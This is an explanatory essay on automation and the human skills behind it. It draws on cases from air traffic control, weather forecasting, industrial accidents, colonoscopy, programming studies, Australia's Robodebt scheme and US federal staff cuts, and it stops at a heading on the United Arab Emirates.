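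The cause was a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. It then checked the code against the airline's original plan, where DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The software stopped to avoid sending controllers corrupt data. The backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan and also stopped, 20 seconds after the plan had arrived.

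Controllers could continue because the system had already stored four hours of flight data. Staff entered changes by hand, but they could process only about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy hour. NATS and Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, limited departures to match. Staff also picked out individual flights that could safely leave without a slot. The review recorded no safety incidents as a direct result of the failure.

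While these people kept the traffic safe, the engineers were trying to find the fault. The people who understood it best joined last.

| Time since the failure | Who was working on it | What they could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first half hour | An on-site engineer | Basic checks and restarts on 50 to 60 systems |
| 34 minutes | A specialist at home | More detailed knowledge of about five systems |
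| 3 hours 15 minutes | The same specialist, now on site | A full restart, which was impossible remotely |
| 3 hours 21 minutes | A design expert | Knowledge of the system, but not of this fault message |
| 4 hours 7 minutes | The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft | Knowledge of how two connected systems exchanged messages |

A messaging system held the faulty plan at the front of its queue and sent it again whenever the engineers restored the connection, so each restart failed. The supplier recognised that the engineers had to move the plan out of the queue, and estimates that it found this solution within 30 minutes of being contacted.

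Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the supplier joined. If NATS had called the supplier an hour into the failure and the repair had taken the same time, processing would have resumed 2 hours and 48 minutes into the failure, more than an hour before the stored data ran out. NATS would probably still have needed some restrictions, because staff can keep up with changes by hand for only about two hours, but the restrictions could have been shorter and milder.

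The case for adding permanent staff is less clear. NATS calculated that having a specialist on site at all times would take 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. It also doubted that these engineers would stay competent, because its specialists learn the systems by working on projects. A manual team able to do 80% of the software's work would need about 200 people and cost £10.75 million a year, and NATS thought it would make too many errors. The CAA's reviewers accepted the case against the manual team but recommended more specialist cover at busy times.

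NATS also had a gap in its knowledge of the software before the failure. The review's addendum reports that the 2018 version contained a check that would have sent the faulty plan to a person and continued processing the others. The supplier left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had never known that the check existed, so it could not have noticed its removal.

### Forecasters who correct the model

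What people add is easier to measure in weather forecasting, because forecasters and models predict the same rain and anyone can compare their predictions with what fell. At the US Weather Prediction Center, forecasters start from computer models and change the predictions where they think the models are wrong. David Novak and colleagues (2014) compared the forecasters' predictions with the models' in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*.

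A common measure for rain forecasts is the threat score:

hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms).

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts an inch of rain in 30 places, misses it in 30 and wrongly predicts it in 40. Her score is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.30. Unlike a plain accuracy rate, the score leaves out the dry places where nobody expected rain.

Over two decades, the forecasters' predictions of an inch or more of rain for the next day were 20–40% better than those of two American models. The forecasters kept this margin as the models improved because they start from the models. They were only 5–15% better than the stronger model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For maximum temperatures several days ahead, their margin over a statistically corrected American model had grown in the previous five years. They improved those temperature forecasts most when they changed them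 by at least 8°F.

But the forecasters did not beat the best automated product, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. Some of the forecasters' apparent skill therefore came from corrections that software could also learn to make. The bail judges' private information was similar, since the algorithm could use it too once somebody recorded it. A forecaster can still add something by recognising situations that the correction handles badly, but she has to beat the corrected forecast to show that she does.

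AI models have made automated forecasts more accurate still. Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) reported that GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, was more accurate than the European Centre's leading physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025, and the American weather agency NOAA followed in December. The GraphCast tests compared one model with another, so they don't show whether a forecaster who starts from an AI prediction still improves it, and neither do the earlier margins of 20–40%.

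Human operators may help automated systems handle rare events. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a physics-based model still did better than leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A forecaster who knows this can give the physics-based model more weight when a record seems possible. A program could do the same if its designers can specify in advance when to switch.

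### Accidents that operators caused

Operators also cause failures that automation would have prevented. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well that supplied Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. For years, the utility's operators had used too little chlorine and recorded false readings. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2002 that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak. The operators lacked the training to understand the danger, and their manual checks did not provide effective oversight.

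Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. Their collision-avoidance systems had issued coordinated instructions for one aircraft to descend and the other to climb. The air traffic controller, who was working alone with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance, had told the second crew to descend, and they followed his instruction instead of the automated one. If both crews had followed their automated instructions, the aircraft would have missed each other.

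At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, pumps started automatically to cool the reactor after a valve stuck open. The operators thought the system contained too much water and cut the flow. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have remained a relatively insignificant incident if they had left the emergency cooling on. The operators overrode a correct automatic response despite their expertise, partly because they had been trained to worry about overfilling and were misled by a control panel light, which showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

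Nobody can work out from accident reports whether operators prevent more harm than they cause, because investigators study the days when something went wrong. An operator who notices a faulty gauge and prevents an accident usually leaves little trace, and so does an automatic shutdown that corrects an operator's mistake. The cases do suggest how to divide work between operators and machines. Walkerton needed continuous measurement and Überlingen needed a response within seconds, both of which machines do better. In Ohio and at NATS, the difficulty was combining facts held by different people, which neither company's software did.

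### AI in the control room

Much of the automation in these cases followed fixed rules or calculated physical quantities. Machine learning adds models that operators may find harder to check. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as pumps and breakers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, gives operators of critical infrastructure voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems.

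It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage, and that staff may misread the AI's outputs or miss a danger because the AI missed it. False alarms can also distract them. It recommends training staff to check outputs against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. Operators in Ohio needed to do this kind of cross-checking when their charts were flat. Staff should also know what to do if the output is wrong.

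The agencies want a person involved before AI actively controls equipment, and say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They recognise that a fault in an active system can escalate before operators notice it. Companies should therefore set limits beyond which the process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

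Returning to conventional automation is often the more realistic option. NATS's manual fallback worked safely, but at less than a tenth of normal capacity. A company that lists "manual operation" in its emergency plan needs to know how much of the network its staff can run manually, and for how long. The agencies leave owners and operators to set their own performance and safety thresholds.

Early projects differ in how much of the operator's job they hand to AI. *MIT Technology Review* reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator planned to test generative AI that reads and analyses reports of equipment outages. Staff would still choose what to do. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that direct aircraft in a simulated copy of British airspace. These agents choose the action, the stage where Onnasch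 and colleagues found the largest losses when people had to take over. A useful trial of either kind of AI would include some AI failures and compare how quickly operators with and without the AI notice a problem and how well they manage the grid or traffic afterwards.

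## What happens to a person's skill when the practice stops?

An air traffic controller who takes over from an AI agent in its first month can rely on her years of directing aircraft herself. After five years of watching the agent, she may find the same job much harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, mainly with examples from automated industrial plants.

### Bainbridge's argument

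A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designer does not know how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over a process manually requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can bring the process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. An operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. When the output starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her adjustment. She also tends to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so she needs more skill than usual.

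An operator's knowledge of the plant fades when she stops running it by hand. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over immediately cannot do that.

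Monitoring is no easier, because people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching for a rare event. An alarm has to detect the event instead, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. When the alarm failed in FirstEnergy's control room in 2003, nobody noticed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Operators get less practice the better the automation works, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also expected some of the damage to appear only with later generations of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand and could still draw on that experience, but their successors would not have it.

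Her paper is mostly argument and contains few measurements, so we can't learn from it how much skill people lose or how quickly. Even a moderate loss could matter. Suppose again that 500 of 10,000 benefit decisions are wrong, and that the overseer wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones, adding 190 errors. If the overseer catches 60% of the wrong decisions, that fixes 300 and reduces total errors by 110. If the overseer catches only 40%, that fixes 200 and reduces the total by only 10.

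### Three reasons for missing an error

Suppose a nurse approves 20 hours of care for a woman who needs 35. The nurse may have lost the skill to judge such cases because automation removed the practice that maintained it, which is called deskilling. She may never have learned the skill. Or she may have the skill but have stopped looking closely.

| What went wrong | In the home care agency | Evidence that would show it |
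|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The nurse used to set hours herself but has spent five years approving the software's figures | The same people do worse without the software than they did before it came, while colleagues who kept practising do not |
| Failure to learn | The nurse joined after the software and has never set an award | Beginners assigned at random to learn with the software do worse without it than beginners who learned by hand |
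| Reduced vigilance | The nurse would see the problem if she read the file, but she expects the figure to be right | The same person catches the error as soon as someone warns her that the software may be wrong |

NASA slides on airline accidents similarly distinguish between crews who lost track of what the aircraft was doing, pilots whose skills had atrophied, and pilots who had never really acquired the skills. The difference matters because a warning may restore a nurse's attention within a minute, but she can't learn from it what a stroke patient needs.

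### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, had them stop flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots still handled the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the mental side of the work, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. The study measured the same people before and after the break, as a test of deskilling should. But these pilots stopped flying altogether, whereas today's airline pilots fly often and leave much of the work to automation.

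In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in airline pilots. Sixteen active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, flew a simulator while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation.

The 16 pilots' manual flying held up fairly well, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows which control movements to make). During the arrival, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15% of the time with both systems off and 8% of the time with full automation, a difference that could easily be chance. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two manual settings, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

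The pilots then had to navigate with radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft along its route. All of them had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment correctly. But four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and seven misjudged by at least two nautical miles where they had to abandon the landing. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers recorded. Most of the pilots remembered how to use the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work".

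Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have reported them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

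Because nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, the study can't show how much skill they had lost. The copilot also had instructions not to point out problems, so a real crew might catch more of them. Reduced vigilance may also explain some of the errors. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it. But some pilots may concentrate less well than others, both in a simulator and elsewhere.

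The results are still a warning for public agencies. A caseworker who reviews awards has to piece together someone's situation and notice when a figure doesn't fit it. That work is closer to the navigation and diagnosis that gave the pilots trouble than to handling the controls.

### Doctors who found fewer growths

Colonoscopy allows a more direct comparison over time. The doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

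*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

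The doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the doctors really had become worse by six points, they were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres more room for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with busier schedules may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many growths they find.

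The patients were different too. More were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate. But the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

The results on days with AI are another reason for caution. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. But the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, slightly below their earlier rate of 28.4% without it, although this difference could be chance. A heavier workload or patients with fewer growths could explain the result, since either would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The data also fit Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that earlier trials exaggerated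 the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. He suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In an experiment that Zhou describes, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was looking for growths. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI's marker might search less actively without it, and might recover quickly once she noticed.

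Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no decline in a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. In the rooms without AI, the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others showed no significant change. But this study was also observational, and it covered only one hospital and left out examinations by novices. The results make rapid loss of skill seem less likely among experienced doctors who, like these, regularly work without AI.

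*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, questions whether the detection rate is the right measure. It argues that the rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If AI adds tiny growths that were already in view, the rate may rise without the inspection becoming more thorough.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that doctors' behaviour changed but call the change "skill reallocation". They think doctors may search each frame less closely and put more effort into other parts of the examination. In their reply to this letter and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to test whether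 the effect is real. The Polish result justifies a randomised trial, but hospitals should not treat it as a measured loss of skill.

### Programmers who never learned

Researchers can test more easily for failure to learn than for loss of skill, because they can assign beginners at random and need only an afternoon. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

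The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The overall gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, and it was largest on the debugging questions, which test whether someone can find the error in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

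Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations or made sure they understood its code averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on their approach. Those who mostly had it write or fix the code averaged between 24% and 39%. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more capable or curious people who would have done well anyway. The random assignment shows that access to this assistant reduced learning on average, but not that asking for explanations prevents the loss. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

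Later experiments have found similar effects with newer tools. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The students with the agent built a better game in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

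When the students then had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did about as well as the others. They started from better code but understood it less. Novices using the agent also produced first versions as accurate as experts' but understood them less well. A manager looking only at the finished game could not have told which students could find a fault in it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate work but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But the review also describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken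 without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

These studies are consistent with the claim that people learn less when the AI does the part of the task they would have learned from, but they don't support a general claim that people learn less with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Ordinary users whose practice records suggested they relied on AI progressed more slowly, but this was not true of users who had qualified for elite competitions. Those who qualified may be people who use AI to supplement their practice, though they could differ from the others in many ways.

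Experienced programmers report losing practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. The survey records their impressions, so it can't show whether their skills have declined.

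### When early help weakens later checking

How software presents its advice can also affect how well people check it later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, which found that people relied on AI more over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think the problem through. When the AI later gave wrong advice, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

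The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is evidence that the effect exists but not that it is large. It also doesn't show which kind of loss was responsible. The participants may have stopped checking, or the direct answers may have kept them from learning enough to recognise a mistake. A further experiment could separate these by warning half the participants just before the first wrong answer. If the warning led them to catch errors again, they had the skill and weren't using it.

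An agency could easily create the same conditions by accident. Suppose it first uses care software on simple cases, where the recommended hours are nearly always right, and moves on to complicated ones after a year. By then its nurses have approved hundreds of good recommendations and may have stopped working out the hours for themselves. Spatola adds that time pressure and productivity targets make this worse, because questioning an output takes longer than approving it.

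### Which lost skills does anyone miss?

Few people today can do long division as fast as a clerk could in 1950, and hardly anyone suffers for it. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots for this reason. A colonoscopist who no longer has to search every frame for growths can concentrate on getting the whole bowel wall into view. Her patients may lose nothing when her own searching gets worse, provided the AI is always on and she and the AI together find at least as many growths as she used to find alone.

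This is a good argument for letting many skills go. Practice also has drawbacks, since a nurse who calculates by hand to stay in practice works more slowly than the software and makes more mistakes. But a calculator is unusually safe to depend on. It almost never gives a wrong answer, and if it breaks, another is nearby. Its user also keeps part of the old skill, because she still has to know whether to multiply or divide, and she can catch a misplaced decimal point if she has a rough idea of the answer.

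Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will ever have to do the task without the tool, judge the tool's output or repair it. Otherwise, somebody has to keep the skill needed for that work. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that skill reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

| Part of the home care decision | Will anyone have to do, judge or repair it unaided? | Is losing the skill harmful? |
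|---|---|---|
| Adding up the points from the survey | Rarely, and anyone can do it slowly from the published rules | No |
| Telling whether 20 hours is enough for this woman | Yes, whenever an overseer reviews an award or the woman appeals | Yes |
| Setting awards when the software is unavailable | Yes, if a fault or a court order stops it for more than a few days | Yes, unless the agency can safely extend existing awards |
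| Correcting the formula when it misjudges a condition | Yes, and a programmer can't do it without someone who knows the condition | Yes |

An agency that relies on a nurse to catch wrong awards has decided that someone must judge them. It can't consistently treat the loss of her ability to assess patients as harmless unless it stops relying on her and finds another safeguard. Not every nurse needs every skill, but the agency needs enough people who can assess patients and be reached in time. Whether it has them depends on whom it keeps and what they teach each other.

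Some of the old skill may also not be worth preserving. Bainbridge argued that if a computer works faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result is acceptable. A nurse would then need to know what happens to people who get 20 hours, but not how to reproduce the formula. The pilot studies suggest that this kind of judgement needs regular practice, while well-learned manual routines survive longer without it.

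The loss from a breakdown can therefore grow while the automation is working well. *L*, the extra loss during a breakdown, was fixed in the earlier formula for when more automation is worthwhile, but it rises as experienced people forget how to do the work by hand and new staff arrive who never learned. An emergency drill in the first year tests people who used to do the work by hand, so a good result doesn't show that staff would pass the same drill in the tenth year.

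## What does an institution lose when it removes the people who did the work?

An agency that still needs people who can assess patients has to decide how many to keep. Suppose ten caseworkers each decide 20 cases a day, 220 days a year, for a total of 44,000 cases a year. The agency introduces software that decides 98% of them, which leaves 880 unusual cases. One experienced caseworker can handle these at four a day, so the agency lets the other nine go.

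One advantage of this plan is that an unusual case now gets almost two hours of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, up from about 22 minutes. But the nine also did work that nobody counted as cases.

### What the other nine were doing

The people who did the work noticed when something had changed. Suppose an agency decides 44,000 cases a year, and a new form leads its software to misread one in 200, which makes 220 wrong decisions. In the old team of ten, each caseworker would have come across about 22 of these cases a year, or nearly two a month, and would soon have mentioned them to a colleague. The one remaining caseworker sees only the cases that the software sets aside. If the software processes the misread forms as ordinary cases, she may never see one, and the agency will learn of the fault only from people who complain.

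The caseworkers also knew why procedures existed. They called employers, for example, because a tax record shows how much someone earned in a year but not in which weeks. A consultant who has never handled a claim may see the call as a delay and remove it. Suppliers can lose this kind of knowledge too, as when the company that rewrote NATS's flight-plan software left out a check that would have isolated the faulty plan.

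The nine caseworkers who were removed also gave the agency time to handle appeals and outages. If 1% of the people whose cases the software decides appeal, that makes about 431 appeals a year. One caseworker deciding four a day would need 108 days for them, and the remaining caseworker's year is already full. If the software stops working, 200 cases still arrive each day. She can decide 20 of them at the old pace, so after four weeks 3,600 people are waiting. Bringing back all nine colleagues would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't reduce it.

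Beginners used to learn from the ordinary cases. A beginner decided about 4,400 cases in her first year, and her colleagues corrected her mistakes. Now a beginner would have to start with the unusual cases, without knowing what an ordinary one looks like. The agency also has no vacancies for beginners, so when the last caseworker resigns, nobody there will be able to do the work.

Suppose each expert has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, and the agency needs a year to replace her.

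| Experts kept | Chance that all of them leave in the same year | Salaries saved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 7 |

With only one expert, the agency has a 56% chance of losing her within five years. Keeping a second expert costs one of the nine salaries the agency hoped to save. The table assumes that people leave independently, so it understates the risk if a pay freeze or a bad manager drives several out together.

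Caseworkers can also challenge suppliers and managers. If a supplier claims that its software is 99% accurate, someone who knows the benefit can ask how accurate it is for people with irregular earnings. The last remaining caseworker can ask this too, but a manager can dismiss one person's concern more easily than the same concern from ten. Even a large staff may fail to stop a bad plan, as happened in Australia.

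### How Robodebt replaced an inquiry with an average

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt, but officers treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment details. The department claimed debts only after these checks. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, describes this practice in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

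Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It made each person responsible for explaining the mismatch, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If they did not respond, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often a whole financial year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

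Suppose a woman earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly claims a benefit, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$400, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. She owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of A$3,900, which a 10% penalty raises to A$4,290.

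Officers had used averages too, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that the figure matched their real income. An average is accurate for someone with a steady wage, and the officers found out whether the wage had been steady.

The scheme covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At their previous pace, officers would have taken 43 years to review them. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files officers had reviewed in a year. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, and Holmes thought these had probably yielded most of the money. Anyone who knew how officers chose their files could have warned that the rest would yield less, but planners assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts.

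The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

The department had warnings before it began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations about putting forward an untested proposal, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as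 before.

The pilot's results were another warning. They implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably wrong, according to passages from the commission's report that the advocacy group Self Employed Australia selected for its *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

In January 2017, a long-serving benefits worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned the department to expect incorrect debts. According to a summary of the whistleblower's complaints, errors included counting the same earnings twice, and officers could not check the software's results against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. Within 15 minutes, the minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply that did not address the incorrect debts. The department publicly dismissed the claims but introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some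 of the claims were valid.

Several other public servants, including frontline officer Colleen Taylor, told the commission that the department had not taken their concerns seriously, The Canberra Times reported. Johnson (2023) reports that some anonymous staff said they and their managers had known the debt recovery was illegal.

Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and throughout 2016 they left staff concerns out of their briefings to the minister. ANU Policy Brief's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* highlights the commission's finding that some senior officials were too responsive to ministers' wishes. An officer who reported a wrong debt was therefore telling her managers something that made their results look worse.

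Checks outside the department failed too. Officials misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. Tribunal members set aside several debts based on averaged income, but the department corrected only those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was unlawful, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, but only after two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court. That month the court declared that such averages could not establish a debt.

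In the Robodebt case, keeping knowledgeable staff was not enough. The department still employed people who understood the fault, and many of them spoke up, but they could no longer correct cases and could not get managers to listen. Their knowledge did help journalists and the commission explain what had gone wrong, although the public would have learned of the wrong debts anyway from the people who received them.

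### What the scheme cost

The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. The scheme instead cost A$971.4 million to run and wind back and saved A$406.2 million, a net loss of A$565.2 million. These are the commission's estimates, quoted in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Some of the expected savings disappeared because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

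In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel the debts others had not yet paid. The debts came to about A$1.75 billion. People in a class action received about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

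The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government had no right to collect. Adding the new settlement to the commission's net loss gives a narrower estimate of about A$1.1 billion. Neither figure measures the harm to the people who received the notices. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme.

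### Staff cuts in the United States

About 317,000 people left the American federal workforce in 2025 and 68,000 joined it, according to the Office of Personnel Management. The Internal Revenue Service's workforce shrank by about a quarter in the first months of that year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted to Congress that better technology and AI could improve tax collection.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former soldiers, is a more detailed example of outsiders using AI to judge unfamiliar work. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. On his second day he wrote a program that used language models to find contracts the VA could do without. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts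 the program had marked as "munchable".

The program gave the models only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, with instructions to spare direct patient care but no information about how the VA operates or which contracts the law requires. The models valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. They marked part of the VA's own purchasing system as unnecessary. They also flagged a contract for internet service, which ProPublica attributed in a separate article to unclear and contradictory instructions. A hospital manager would know that patients depend on the internet connection even though it isn't direct patient care.

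The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments. That overlap doesn't prove that the program caused the cancellations. The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and Lavingia said that staff had corrected the program's errors. ProPublica reported that the VA counted nearly 600 cancelled contracts in total, while Democrats on a Senate committee counted 655.

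The value of those reviews depends on how much time and information staff had. Before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters, or about 40 words. An expert could say in that space that a machine needs maintenance, but could hardly explain which research would stop without it. It is unclear whether the same limits applied to contracts on Lavingia's list.

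The administration also aimed to cut about 80,000 of the VA's nearly 500,000 staff. In July 2025 the VA dropped its plan for mass layoffs and said it would lose nearly 30,000 people by the end of September through retirements, resignations and unfilled posts. This avoids dismissals but gives the agency less control over who leaves, so it may lose the only person who knows a particular contract.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

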